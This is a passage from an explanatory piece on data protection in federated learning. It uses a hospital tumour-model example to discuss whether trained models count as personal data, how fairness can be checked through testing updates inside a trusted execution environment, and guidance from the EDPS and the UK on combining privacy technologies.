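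The paper's advice to assess anonymity case by case applies to finished models as well as updates. If someone could extract information about a patient from the tumour model, the model might count as personal data, and the company would have legal duties towards people it has never dealt with. A low ε and the results of membership tests would be useful evidence, but neither alone would settle the legal question.

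Fairness is also harder to check in a federation. The EDPS notes that nobody can compare the hospitals' data directly, which makes poor quality and bias harder to find. It suggests comparing statistical summaries or testing whether each participant's update improves the shared model. In the example, only the aggregator's TEE receives individual updates, so the approved program would have to run that test. It would also need test scans from children and other small groups, because an update can improve the overall score while making the model worse for them.

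The paper recommends TEEs and differential privacy, among other safeguards, but cautions that no privacy technology "is a silver bullet". The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) similarly advises organisations to assess what an attacker could learn from updates, then combine federated learning with other privacy technologies if they find a risk. The hospitals would need to complete this assessment before they approve an image, since it may change the program, the privacy budget or their decision to take part.
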